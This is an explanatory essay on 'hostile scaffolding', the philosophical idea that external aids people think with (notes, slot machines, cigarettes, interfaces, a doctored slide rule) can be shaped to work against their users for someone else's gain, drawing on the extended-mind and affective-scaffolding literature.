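# Hostile scaffolding: how tools people think with can be built to exploit them

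## Cognitive offloading, scaffolding and the extended mind

A written list saves its owner from having to remember its contents, but anyone with access to it can change what the owner will later rely on. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) tested this on students at the University of Waterloo in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*. In one experiment, 40 students listened to lists of about twenty unrelated words and typed them into a computer file, which they could consult when later asked to write out the words. During the fourth list, while the student's screen was off, a researcher secretly typed in one extra word. Every student copied it out. In a later test without the file, 60% of the students said that the extra word had been on the list. They said the same of 66% of the words they had heard and 2.5% of words that were new to them.

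Hostile scaffolding is external structure, such as a list, a display or an app, that people rely on to think but that works against them and serves someone else who helped place or shape it. The philosophers Ryan Timms and David Spurrett set out the concept in *Hostile Scaffolding* (2023), with electronic gambling machines and casino management systems as their main cases. They built it from older work in psychology and philosophy on how people use their surroundings to think.

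### Cognitive offloading

Psychologists call what the students did with the file cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as using physical action to change what a task requires a person to process, so that the task takes less mental work. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offloading that leaves the world as it was, such as counting on one's fingers, from offloading that changes the state of an object, such as writing a note. The difference matters here because other people can tamper with a note much more easily than with someone's fingers.

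Most offloading is so ordinary that people hardly notice it. Someone who wants to dress smartly in the morning hangs a jacket on the bathroom door handle the night before. A cook lays out half-prepared ingredients in order and can then find each one at a glance. A person doing a jigsaw turns a piece by hand to see whether it fits, which is easier than imagining it turned. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio measured this last kind of saving in 1994 by studying players of Tetris, the computer game in which falling shapes have to fit into gaps. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) reports their finding that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often pressed the button to find out whether a shape would fit. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, meaning actions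 taken to make thinking easier.

According to the survey of earlier work in *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload*, adults offload more when a task is demanding and when they perform badly without help, and they go by their beliefs about their own ability even when those beliefs are wrong. Risko and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who expected to have information at hand later were worse at recalling it unaided. Together, these findings suggest that people rely most on outside aids where they are least able to check them.

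### Scaffolding

Offloading is something a person does, while scaffolding is the structure outside the person, whoever put it there. The word entered English-language psychology in 1976, when David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross used it for the help a tutor gives a child who cannot yet solve a puzzle alone. Many scholars credit the idea to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose "zone of proximal development" covers the tasks that a learner can manage only with a guide. Shvarts and Bakker (2019), in *The early history of the scaffolding metaphor*, found a more complicated history. Timms (2022), in *Hostile Scaffolding*, a master's dissertation with the same title as the later joint paper, reports from their research that Vygotsky used the word just once, in his notebooks. His colleague Alexander Luria seems to have written the passage that applies the word to the furniture and adult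 hands that hold up a child who is learning to walk. Wood, Bruner and Ross drew on the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who compared a beginner's deliberate corrections of each movement to the wooden scaffolds around an unfinished stone building.

In all of these uses the scaffolding comes down once the learner is competent. The philosopher Andy Clark dropped that condition in *Being There* (1997), where scaffolding means any "exploitation of external structure". Clark's examples include the routines of a large office, in which a slip of paper in a tray prompts one clerk's small step and the result prompts the next clerk's. Nobody expects the office to stop needing its paperwork. Timms similarly observes that people don't keep a calendar in the hope of one day planning without it. Some philosophers dislike this broader use of the word. *Why scaffolding is the wrong metaphor* argues that it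 poorly describes the help people get from mathematical notation, but concedes that it is now a dead metaphor and that campaigning against it is pointless.

The idea of scaffolding came from teaching children, where the tutor wants the child to succeed, and later work kept the assumption that scaffolding helps. Timms and Spurrett note that the examples in this later literature are overwhelmingly helpful, and that its writers have shown little interest in a strict definition. They needed one to include hostile scaffolding, so they define cognitive scaffolding as "external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task".

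The terms are deliberately broad. "External" means to a significant extent outside the skull or skin. "Structure" includes objects, mechanisms, timed processes, symbol systems, public language and the activity of other people. "Cognitive" covers feeling and motivation as well. The structure can be something made, like road markings, or something found, like the perch that gives a hawk the best view of its hunting ground. The definition does not assume that the person could have done the task unaided.

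The definition uses "changes" rather than "reduces" or "eases". This matters because if scaffolding had to help by definition, harmful scaffolding would be a contradiction in terms. Easing a task is also different from serving the person doing it. In the Waterloo experiment, the doctored file saved the students as much memory work as an honest file would have, even though it misled them. Timms and Spurrett therefore first settle what counts as scaffolding, and only then call it benign if it serves the person's interests, or hostile if it undermines them for someone else's gain.

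It also follows that a thing is scaffolding only for a particular person at a particular task. Timms and Spurrett give the example of a playlist that keeps one person exercising but that another finds unbearable.

### Extended minds and scaffolded minds

A year after *Being There*, Clark and David Chalmers made the stronger claim that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In their best-known example, Inga and Otto both want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address. They argue that the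 notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that we explain both walks by a desire to see the exhibition and a belief about where it is. Their argument rests on a more general principle that if we would call a process part of someone's thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers then imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but who once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street. If the two men have different beliefs about where the museum is, the difference lies in their notebooks.

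Critics such as Adams and Aizawa reply that a notebook may cause and support thinking without being part of it. Clark and Chalmers did not want to count every handy reference book as part of the mind, and they picked out four features of Otto's case. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically accepts what he reads there, and he consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers regard the first three as crucial and leave open whether belief requires the fourth.

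That fourth feature matters if someone tampers with the notebook. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a newly planted entry, but give no categorical answer. If belief requires past endorsement, the forged address is only a false note, since Otto never endorsed it; otherwise, the forger has given Otto a belief. They add that the mere possibility of tampering does not disqualify the notebook, because a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. They also say that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

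Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, objects to the third feature, automatic acceptance. He argues that the world outside the head is full of deliberate deception, so anyone who relies on it has to be on guard. That takes effort, and a person who checks each entry no longer accepts it automatically. Parsell (2006) sets out this objection and replies that checking need not add to the mental load, either because a brain organised as a widely distributed network can do it with little effort or because people can offload the checking as well.

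Students in the Waterloo experiment did not check their notes very much. After the test, the researchers told them that a word might have been added to the last list and asked them to pick it out. Only 28% did so, compared with the 5% or so expected from guessing. The students did have some doubts, averaging 50% for the extra word and 85% for the genuine ones when asked how sure they were that each had been read to them. In a companion experiment, some students wrote the extra word down while giving it a confidence of zero. Risko and colleagues acknowledge that these students may have thought they were supposed to copy whatever the file contained. Three earlier rounds with an unaltered file had also taught the students to trust it, and nothing was at stake. People might check more carefully with money at stake, but outside the laboratory, too, they usually have no particular reason to suspect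 their own notes.

Sterelny's 2010 proposal covers more cases than the extended mind and makes a weaker claim, since it doesn't require a resource to be part of anybody's mind. He argues that human mental capacities depend on resources in the environment and have been transformed by them, and that people make, keep and pass on many of these resources because they improve thinking. He compares this to a beaver building a dam, which changes the conditions of life for the beaver and its descendants. *Scaffoldings of the affective mind* (Colombetti and Krueger, 2015) explains that Sterelny does not reject the extended mind as false. He treats Otto's notebook as a limiting case, in which a single person uses a resource that he trusts highly and has fitted closely to himself. Many other supports for thinking are quite different. Elizabethan actors received only their own parts and had little rehearsal,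 so the company hung up a "plot", a chart of the play that each actor could use to follow the scenes. Because the whole company used the chart, it is hard to see whose mind it would have been part of.

Scaffolding can be hostile whether or not it is part of the mind. Suppose a swindler changes the address in Otto's notebook to bring him to a particular street. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the swindler has changed part of Otto's mind (leaving aside the worry about past endorsement). On Sterelny's, the swindler has corrupted something that Otto's mind depends on. Otto goes to the wrong street either way. Timms and Spurrett say that their interest is in scaffolding, not in the boundaries of minds. *Introduction: Scaffolding Bad* (Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton 2025), which opens a collection of papers on harms of this kind, also takes no side on whether outside resources are literally parts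 of minds.

Timms and Spurrett also describe deep scaffolding, which does a significant part of the processing itself. They treat this as a version of the claim that cognition can extend beyond the body, which they consider weaker than the claim that minds can. Someone who rejects both claims can still describe the same cases as heavy dependence on an outside process, and the exploitation would be just as real.

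### Scaffolding for feelings

People also arrange their surroundings to change how they feel. They put on music to get through a workout, or wear bright clothes on a dull day. The sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann found that women's handbags often hold charms, photographs and old tickets that keep up their owners' spirits. Colombetti and Krueger apply Sterelny's framework to such cases. Philosophers now use the term "affective scaffolding" for scaffolding that causes, sustains or changes moods, feelings and motivation.

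The framework places each resource along three dimensions: how far people trust it, how far it has become individualised or entrenched, and whether one person or a group uses it. Colombetti and Krueger treat individualisation and entrenchment as a single dimension. Saarinen (2020), in *What can the concept of affective scaffolding do for us?*, describes them separately, which is clearer because a tool can suit its owner very well even if the owner constantly notices it.

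Trust means something different for feelings than for facts. A doctor who trusts an MRI scan expects it to be accurate, while a commuter who trusts an album to calm her down expects it to change how she feels. Colombetti and Krueger place the occasional cheering holiday at one end of this dimension of trust and addiction at the other, where a person regularly uses something they regard as indispensable for reaching a certain state. So a product can fully deserve this kind of trust, because it produces the expected feeling every time, and still be bad for the person who relies on it. Checking facts, which would expose a forged address, would not reveal this problem.

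Individualisation means fitting a resource to one user. Chefs adapt their knives to themselves and adapt to the knives in turn, and they work less well with a standard set. The maker of a product can also arrange the fitting. Colombetti and Krueger cite fieldwork by the anthropologist Natasha Schüll on gambling machines that adjust to each customer's rate of play.

A resource is entrenched when it is so much a part of what someone does that they no longer notice it as a separate thing. The standard example is a blind person's white cane, through which the user feels the pavement without noticing the cane. One gambler told Schüll that the machine felt "like it's an extension of me". Colombetti and Krueger add that trust and individualisation reinforce each other, as people rely more on what fits them and what they rely on comes to fit them better. This is good for a cane user, but with a device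 that works against its user, it means that people pay less attention to the device as they grow more dependent on it.

Saarinen complains that the concept is very loose. Colombetti and Krueger's examples range from playing an instrument to taking Prozac, and by that standard most feelings would count as scaffolded. He recommends that philosophers accept the breadth and work with it. The looseness is less of a problem for Timms and Spurrett, who always ask about a particular person and task. Colombetti and Krueger mostly describe people arranging their own surroundings for their own sake. Saarinen, following the philosophers Jan Slaby and Joel Krueger, notes that other people set up such surroundings too, sometimes without the consent or even the awareness of those whose feelings they shape. This point matters more for Timms and Spurrett's purposes. Saarinen's example is an employee who never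 quite feels away from work, because a phone makes constant availability possible and the workplace has come to demand it.

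## How to tell hostile scaffolding from scaffolding that serves its user

A work phone that keeps an employee partly occupied with work all evening suits the employer, and some employees like it too. To judge whether the phone is hostile, one has to know not only whether it tires the employee but also who gains from the arrangement and whether those who gain helped create it. Timms and Spurrett based their criteria on Sterelny's earlier idea about animals that live in misleading surroundings.

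### Sterelny on hostile environments

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Sterelny compares environments by how safely an animal can act on what it perceives. An environment is informationally transparent if the signals an animal can detect are reliable guides to action, as the stars are for many migrating birds. It is translucent if those signals match the things that matter to the animal only in complicated ways, so that one signal may go with several states of affairs. Translucence often arises without interference from other organisms, but Sterelny calls an environment hostile when other organisms with competing interests have made its signals less reliable. Competition alone isn't enough, since two birds can compete for the same worm without either making the world more misleading for the other.

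Sterelny's examples include fireflies of the genus *Photuris*. Males of other firefly species flash to find mates, and females of their own species flash back. A *Photuris* female gives the same reply, and when a male arrives she tries to catch and eat him. According to *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, the meal gives her nutrients and energy, as well as defensive chemicals that she cannot make herself and that protect her and her eggs from predators. She can exploit the males' rule of approaching a reply only because it usually leads them to a mate, since otherwise they would not follow it.

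*Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* points out that losses like these can start an evolutionary race between deceiver and deceived. Timms's dissertation recounts Sterelny's example of reed warblers, in whose nests cuckoos lay their eggs. A warbler that accepted every egg would end up raising cuckoos, so warblers judge an egg by its size and colour, when it appeared and whether they have seen a cuckoo nearby. Cuckoos lay quickly while the warblers are out foraging, and their eggs have come to look more like those of their hosts. Sterelny thinks people are better protected, though not immune, because they can form a belief about their surroundings without having to respond to it in any one way.

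Ants come closest to the human case, since they build a system of signals for their own benefit. They mark trails to food with scent and recognise their nestmates by chemical cues. Certain beetles copy the ants' scent and begging gestures. The ants feed these beetles and even let them eat the colony's larvae.

### The definitions and the test

Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding benign when it serves the person attempting the task, and hostile when it undermines that person's interests and serves somebody else's. A calendar that wastes its owner's time or leads them to misread dates is neither, because nobody benefits from it.

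This definition is still too broad. Suppose someone finds a time-management tool so absorbing that they neglect the work they were trying to organise, and a competitor beats them. The tool has harmed its user and the competitor has gained, but the competitor had nothing to do with the tool. Timms and Spurrett therefore add that the beneficiary must be "in the loop", meaning that they influence where the structure is or what its important features are. If the competitor recommended the tool hoping it would waste the user's time, that is attempted hostile scaffolding, and if the plan works, it is actual hostile scaffolding.

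The criteria amount to five questions, which one can try out on the doctored word list from the Waterloo experiment:

1. What is the task? The student has to write out the words on a list.
2. Does the structure change what the task demands of the person? It does, because the student can read the words from the file instead of remembering them.
3. Does it undermine the person's interests? The student writes down a word that was never on the list.
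4. Who gains from that? The researchers do, since the students' mistakes are their data.
5. Does the one who gains influence the structure? The researchers typed in the extra word.

The doctored file was therefore hostile scaffolding, though a very mild case. The students lost some accuracy in an experiment and soon heard that someone might have added a word. Scaffolding can be hostile without being wicked, because "hostile" describes who gains from whose loss.

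Scaffolding that harms its user without profiting anyone who shaped it is neither benign nor hostile. Timms's dissertation calls it harmful scaffolding and gives the example of a slide rule so convoluted that it makes the sums harder. The maker might still earn money from selling it, but for scaffolding to be hostile, the gain has to come from the harm. Timms and Spurrett write that hostile scaffolding undermines the user and "by doing so" serves someone else. The slide-rule maker would presumably sell at least as many good slide rules, so the maker gains nothing from the user's difficulties.

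Scaffolding can be hostile without anyone intending harm. Timms points out that requiring intent would exclude many of the animal cases that inspired the idea. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* gives an example from the history of cigarettes. Tobacco producers began to cure leaves with piped hot air because curing over flames was risky and wasteful. With some kinds of tobacco, the new method gave a milder smoke that people could draw into their lungs, where they absorb nicotine faster than in the mouth. Nobody had planned this, but producers kept the method. Spurrett takes a feature's function to be whatever explains why people go to the trouble of keeping it, and producers kept this one because it helped make smokers addicted.

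Leaving out intent creates a problem if the competitor recommended the time-management tool in good faith and then profited from the result. Taken literally, the criteria make the tool hostile, since the competitor gained and also introduced the user to it, but that seems wrong. One solution is to require that the gain help explain why the structure is there or why it stays as it is. The firefly's false reply persists because it feeds fireflies, and hot-air curing persisted because it sold cigarettes, but the competitor's later profit doesn't explain the recommendation. A company that keeps whichever version of its product earns the most, without asking why, would also meet this requirement.

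Whether scaffolding is hostile depends on the task, the user and who benefits, so the same object can be hostile in one setting and not in another. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that when technology turns parts of life into a game, simple scores draw people away from the harder task of working out what is good for them. If Nguyen is right, Timms and Spurrett say, an activity tracker may serve its user badly, but it isn't hostile if the harm is a by-product that benefits nobody. It would become hostile if an exploitative employer used it to get more work out of staff at their expense.

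### Slide rules, sunglasses, cigarettes and high heels

Timms and Spurrett imagine a slide rule that helps its owner calculate but also brings back memories of a cruel mathematics teacher. The slide rule is benign for the task of multiplying but no help for the task of staying in a good mood. It still isn't hostile, because nobody, including the teacher, benefits from the owner's bad mood.

Timms's dissertation applies the criteria to sunglasses, building on work by the philosopher Marco Viola. In the example, a buyer questions a used-car seller and tries to judge from the seller's face whether the answers are true. The seller exaggerates while wearing dark glasses, so the buyer misses the seller's worried glances and buys the car. Timms counts the sunglasses as shallow hostile scaffolding because they hide cues but do none of the buyer's thinking. The same reasoning would apply to poker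 players who hide their eyes from opponents, although many players regard that as part of the game.

The sunglasses fit the written definition better than the idea behind it. Timms and Spurrett describe hostile scaffolding as exploiting people's capacity to rely on outside structure, but the car buyer relies on the seller's face, and the sunglasses only get in the way. If anything that makes a task harder for one person and benefits another is hostile scaffolding, then so is a loud noise made to distract a rival. It seems better to keep the term for structures that people rely on, as the students relied on their file.

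Spurrett suggests that the cigarette may be the most successful affective technology ever, meaning a technology for influencing feelings and motivation. A cigarette takes less time and skill to light than a pipe, its smoke is smoother, and the smoker can control the dose of nicotine quickly and finely. Producers bred tobacco for more nicotine and added substances that help to release it. Smokers come to trust cigarettes to bring about a certain state, and this affects their decision whether to smoke, because smoking is an unusually quick and dependable way to reach that state. Spurrett counts the cigarette as hostile because it damages smokers' health while the companies that designed it depend on repeat purchases.

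Spurrett calls high-heeled shoes oppressive rather than hostile, even though they also harm the people who use them. Medical studies find that wearers have worse balance, take shorter and slower steps, and suffer pain that can reach the neck. Pain and near-falls teach them to move cautiously. Practice helps, but it never restores the ease of flat shoes. When Gal Gadot played Wonder Woman, she performed in trainers and the film-makers added the heels by computer. Spurrett argues that heels help to produce the slower, less capable woman of patriarchal stereotype, and that the pressure to wear them falls mainly on women. He doesn't class them as hostile because their harms and benefits pass through a large system of norms and institutions, whereas in a hostile case one agent gains directly at another's expense.

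A tobacco company's income depends on addiction, which is a large part of the harm cigarettes do. Shoemakers likewise design and profit from high heels, but their income doesn't obviously depend on the wearer's unsteadiness, and a comfortable shoe with the same look might sell even better. Spurrett is also unsure whether heels are scaffolding at all. Philosophers often use trust to distinguish scaffolding from the rest of a person's surroundings, and heels make their wearers trust their own bodies less. He suggests that experienced wearers may trust the shoes for some things, such as their social effect, but admits that this answer may not be entirely satisfying.

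### Local and overall interests

Timms and Spurrett have two ways of deciding what a user's interests are. The simpler way is to infer them from the task. Anyone adding up a bill, for example, has an interest in getting the right total, which Timms and Spurrett call a local interest. The harder way is to defend a view of what would be good for the person overall. These are the person's actual interests, which the person may not know about or appreciate. Timms's dissertation links actual interests to flourishing but doesn't offer a full theory of what flourishing is.

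A structure can serve a local interest and harm an overall one. In an example from the dissertation, Joseph leaves a wine bottle where he will see it, to remind himself to buy more wine. The reminder works, but if Joseph is an alcoholic, it is also bad for him. Suppose his drinking gets worse, he loses his job and a junior colleague, Jess, is promoted in his place. The bottle was harmful but not hostile, because Jess had nothing to do with it. Now suppose that Jess, who knows about the drinking, has been breaking into his flat every night to leave empty bottles on the kitchen counter. That would be hostile scaffolding, even though each bottle still reminds him to buy wine.

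Local interests are easier to establish than overall interests, but judging a tool by them misses harm that comes from doing a task successfully. If the smoker's task is to get nicotine, the cigarette works well, so the case against cigarettes has to rest on the smoker's overall interests. That case is easy to make when the harm is lung disease, but much harder when people disagree about what a good life involves, for example about how many hours of light entertainment are too many.

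The choice of task can also determine whether scaffolding counts as hostile. A slot machine serves a player whose task is to become absorbed in playing, but it may hinder the same player in deciding whether to stop. Timms and Spurrett concentrate on the decision about stopping because gamblers face it repeatedly, and because a player who stops gambling stops losing money to the casino. These are good reasons in the case of gambling, but anyone who calls another product hostile has to show that its users face the task in question and that their interests diverge from the provider's on that task.

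### Choice, mixed effects and interests that scaffolding has shaped

People buy cigarettes and play slot machines voluntarily, and many enjoy them, but Timms and Spurrett argue that choosing an activity does not settle every decision that comes up during it. Someone who goes to a casino for fun, prepared to lose some money, still has to decide from time to time whether they have had enough. As for overall interests, they rely on the claim, which hardly anyone would dispute, that a person who isn't a gambling addict has no interest in becoming one.

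Spurrett concedes that a casino does no harm to customers who accept the odds for an evening they enjoy, as some doubtless do. The same machine can therefore be hostile to one player and not to another. A person's free choice to use a product is some evidence that it serves their interests. It is better evidence if they know how the product works and can stop without much difficulty, but both conditions are often in doubt in the cases that matter most.

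A product can also help its user in some ways and harm them in others. Some women love their high heels, and Spurrett accepts that some may be right to think they come out ahead overall. Such mixed effects are easier to handle when judging one task at a time. An app could be benign for finding a friend's address and hostile for deciding when to put the phone down. Calling the whole app hostile is harder to justify, because it requires weighing gains against losses across many tasks and users. Timms and Spurrett say that hostility need not be all or nothing, but they give no method for reaching an overall judgment.

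To call scaffolding hostile, one compares its effects with the user's interests. But *Scaffolded Agents, for Better or Worse* (2025) points out that people and their interests are partly products of social and technological scaffolding, so the scaffolding being judged may have helped create the standard for judging it. The paper concludes that judgments based on interests are somewhat uncertain. It discusses marketing that sells people a continuing service instead of a product, and the digital systems on which social life and work now depend. Someone who has organised their friendships through one platform since childhood may have a real interest in staying on it, but the platform helped create that interest.

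The objection does not affect every interest equally. Whether a word was on a list has nothing to do with how the student's tastes developed, so local interests are fairly safe once the task is fixed. Some overall interests are also hard to attribute to a product, since people need their health and enough money for food and rent whatever else they have come to want. But there is real uncertainty about preferences that fall between these, about how to spend time, whom to be friends with and how much work to take on. The uncertainty also applies to favourable verdicts, because a user who says that an app serves their interests perfectly may be reporting interests that the app has encouraged.

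### Neighbouring accounts of harmful surroundings

Other writers had already complained that research on scaffolding was too optimistic, and their accounts cover different cases. In *4E cognition and the dogma of harmony* (2020), Jesper Aagaard criticises the assumption that people and their technologies all work together towards the same end. He argues that people can lose skills, as when those who always follow satellite navigation become worse at finding their own way. They can also form bad habits, such as picking up a phone during a conversation when they meant to pay attention. Some people install programs that block their own internet access so they can concentrate, which Aagaard takes as a sign that the technology has not simply made them more capable.

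Aagaard's account does not consider who benefits, so it covers satellite navigation that weakens its users' sense of direction even if nobody profits from this. Timms classes such a case as harmful scaffolding at worst, rather than hostile. The distracting phone could be hostile, but only if a company gains from the distraction and has influenced the features that cause it.

Jan Slaby's *Mind Invasion* (2016) is about institutions, especially companies with strong cultures. A new employee notices how colleagues joke, dress and speak to their superiors. The employee may feel awkward at first but gradually picks up the same habits, meeting approval for fitting in and disapproval for failing to. They begin to worry about unanswered emails at weekends. Slaby calls this mind invasion when the new habits go against the person's earlier outlook and damage their flourishing in the long run. He blames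 philosophers' neglect of such cases on what he calls the user/resource model, in which a person with clear goals picks up a tool to achieve them. Philosophers who rely on this model don't ask whether the person's surroundings have shaped those goals.

Comparing a person's interests with their earlier outlook partly solves the problem of interests that scaffolding has shaped. One can ask, for example, what the employee cared about before taking the job. But a good education also changes what people care about, and some people have no earlier outlook to compare. Slaby's second condition, about flourishing, keeps a good education from counting as hostile, but it brings back the question of what flourishing is.

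Mind invasion is about feelings and habits, and Timms and Spurrett regard the scaffolding involved as mostly shallow. Hostile scaffolding also covers deep cases, misleading information and exploitation outside institutions. The two overlap when an employer benefits from employees constantly checking email and has promoted the culture that encourages it. Spurrett thinks Slaby might also count the cigarette as mind invasion, although its harm doesn't depend on a workplace. High heels might also qualify where a dress code requires them.

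In *Oppressive Things* (2021), Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner start from groups. They argue that an object is oppressive if it is biased in the same direction as an oppressive system, is causally embedded in that system, and is both a product of the system and a help in sustaining it. One of their examples is the Shirley card, which Kodak introduced in the 1950s for colour-balancing photographs. Technicians adjusted their prints until the woman pictured on the card, who had ivory skin, brown hair and red lipstick, looked right. As a result, darker skin came out badly lit or oversaturated.

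The Shirley card reveals a limit in the criteria for hostile scaffolding. The technician who uses the card does the job correctly by the card's standard, but the harm falls on the people in other photographs, who never use it. Timms and Spurrett's definition concerns the interests of the person attempting the task, so it doesn't clearly cover the people harmed. Timms suggests that one could treat the oppressed group as the ones who suffer and the dominant group as the beneficiary, but leaves the details to later work. In their joint paper, Timms and Spurrett propose the term "oppressive scaffolding" for cases that make more sense in terms of groups.

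Liao and Huebner's account also leaves out some cases. A slot machine rigged against every player alike would not be oppressive in their sense, since no group would suffer more than another. For Timms and Spurrett, a machine that exploits everyone who plays it is a central example of hostility. Liao and Huebner recognise, however, that the gambling industry as a whole exploits class differences. Which account to use depends partly on what one wants to explain. The concept of hostility is useful for tracing a particular gain to a particular loss. When nobody in particular benefits, as with high heels, looking for a culprit is likely to be a distraction.

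### Dark patterns as hostile patterns

Hostility can also help define dark patterns, which are interface designs that lead users to act against their own interests and for the provider's. Researchers, regulators and lawyers have defined them in different ways, and the term now appears in EU law. Timms (2025), in *All ‘Dark patterns’ Are ‘Hostile patterns’*, argues that their common feature is hostility in Sterelny's sense. A hostile pattern is a digital interface whose influence on users undermines their interests and serves those of the platform or service. This definition is broader than that of hostile scaffolding because it doesn't require a change in a task's cognitive demands, so an interface could be a hostile pattern without helping anyone think.

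In Sterelny's animal examples, losing means dying or failing to breed, which is of little use for measuring what someone loses to an unwanted subscription. Timms describes the various harms of dark patterns by drawing on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose *Harm to Others* (1984) explains harm as a setback to an interest. People have an interest in something when they have a stake in how it turns out. On this view, losing money, time or privacy can each be a harm, and these losses need not be reduced to a single scale. Feinberg also separates this broad sense of harm from a narrower one, in which the setback must also wrong the person. Sterelny's use of "hostility" corresponds only to the broad sense. A firefly sets back the interests of its prey without wronging it, so we need a further argument to show that a hostile interface wrongs its users.

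Zong and Jackson (2023) call a design dark when it works in a way that violates users' expectations and benefits the provider at the users' expense. They want to give designers a standard to aim for instead of a list of things to avoid. Timms's definition is better at handling tricks that have become familiar. If customers all expect cancelling a subscription to take an hour on the phone, the hour no longer violates their expectations, but it still takes up their time and makes money for the company.

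*Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* (2025), an article in the *Indiana Law Journal*, identifies the fault as wrongful self-dealing, where a company uses its control over a design in ways that harm a vulnerable party. The article models its proposal on existing legal rules against self-dealing, which gives regulators existing law to build on. Hostility covers both a service that exploits people who have come to depend on it and a fake shop that a stranger sets up to collect card numbers. Disloyalty fits the first case better, since the stranger never owed the victims any particular loyalty.

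Whether all dark patterns are hostile depends on how the term "dark pattern" is defined. If it means a design that works for the provider and against the user, then all dark patterns are hostile almost by definition. The claim is more controversial if the term covers any design that gets around people's judgement. For example, a pension app might trick its users into saving more, to their lasting benefit. Someone who cares mainly about autonomy would object to the trick, but the app is not hostile by Timms's definition, because it leaves its users better off.

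The framework is more useful for distinguishing dark patterns from what designers call anti-patterns, which are designs that simply work badly. A clumsy checkout page that loses orders annoys customers and costs the shop money, so it benefits no one. Other cases are harder to tell apart from the outside. A cancel button at the bottom of a long page looks the same whether a careless designer put it there or a company found that fewer customers left when they couldn't see it. It may also have been put there carelessly and then kept because it was profitable. To find out, an investigator would need to know how much the company earns from hiding the button, whether anyone there proposed moving it, and what happened to the proposal.

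## Why deep offloading lets others manipulate thinking itself

A hidden cancel button makes it harder to leave a service, but the customer still does all the thinking about whether to leave. When people rely on a tool for part of their thinking, someone who alters the tool can change the conclusions those people reach, even when they start from true information and make no mistakes.

### Shallow and deep scaffolding

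Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding shallow when it works mainly as a cue or label, and deep when it does a significant part of the processing itself. The sign on a toilet door is shallow because the reader supplies all the knowledge of language or conventional pictures needed to understand it. A slide rule is deep because the user only moves strips of wood or plastic and reads off a product without working it out mentally.

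The difference is one of degree, as Timms and Spurrett show by comparing a month planner with a bag of paper notes marked "April". Both can hold the same appointments. To find two free weekdays in a row, the owner of the bag has to take out the notes, put the dates in order and look for a gap. The planner already has the dates in order, so its owner can see the gap at a glance. Underground railway maps save work in a similar way, by distorting distances and directions to make the connections between stations easier to follow.

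Some scaffolding falls between shallow and deep. A single spot of ant scent is only a cue, but a trail of spots also carries information about direction and distance, and its strength indicates how much food lies at the end. Timms and Spurrett call the trail less shallow than the spot. By the same standard, the word list in the Waterloo experiment was fairly shallow, like Otto's notebook, because it stored a lot but processed very little. Deep scaffolding can be benign or hostile, since depth doesn't depend on whose interests the scaffolding serves.

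### A slide rule and a doctored slide rule

A slide rule turns multiplication into the adding of lengths. It relies on logarithms. The logarithm of a number is the power of ten that gives that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2, because 10² = 100. Multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms:

log ab = log a + log b

The maker of a slide rule marks each number at a distance from the start of the scale proportional to its logarithm. On a 25 cm scale running from 1 to 10, 2 is 7.53 cm from the start, 4 is at 15.05 cm and 8 is at 22.58 cm. To multiply 2 by 4, the user lines up the 1 on a sliding scale with the 2 on a fixed scale, then reads the number on the fixed scale opposite the sliding scale's 4. That point is 7.53 + 15.05 = 22.58 cm along the fixed scale, where the maker has marked 8.

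Spurrett, in *The Extended Cuckoo*, quotes the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins on why such tools are useful. The user only has to line up scales, which is easy, to do mathematics that would otherwise be hard. Because the tool does the rest, the user can line up the scales perfectly and still get a wrong answer.

Suppose that a timber merchant gives customers a slide rule for working out prices. It has one fixed scale above the slide, where the customer sets the first number, and another below it, where the customer reads the answer. The merchant has printed the lower scale slightly too far to the left, by 25 × log 1.02 cm, or about 2 mm. On a logarithmic scale, moving every number by the same distance multiplies every reading by the same factor:

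log a + log b + log 1.02 = log (1.02 × ab)

Every product therefore comes out 2% too high, and 2 times 4 gives 8.16. A customer buying 37 planks at £16.40 each should pay £606.80 but reads about £619. (The trick needs a separate scale for answers. On many slide rules the user sets the first number and reads the answer on the same fixed scale, so shifting that scale would make no difference.)

The merchant could have got the same £619 by listing the planks at £16.73. The customer would have reasoned correctly from a false input, and the error would have affected only calculations that used that price. With the doctored rule, every input is true and the error is in the process. It affects every multiplication the customer does with the rule, including ones the merchant never thought about, such as the area of the customer's floor. The error also compounds, so if the customer multiplies the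 result by a third number, the answer is about 4% too high (1.02 × 1.02 = 1.0404).

The obvious checks do not reveal the fault. Repeating the calculation gives the same answer, and so does swapping the two numbers. Working backwards also seems to confirm it. To divide 8.16 by 4, the customer lines up the 4 on the slide with 8.16 on the lower scale, then reads exactly 2 on the upper scale opposite the slide's 1. A customer who already suspected the rule could expose it by multiplying 1 by 1, but few people would think to try that.

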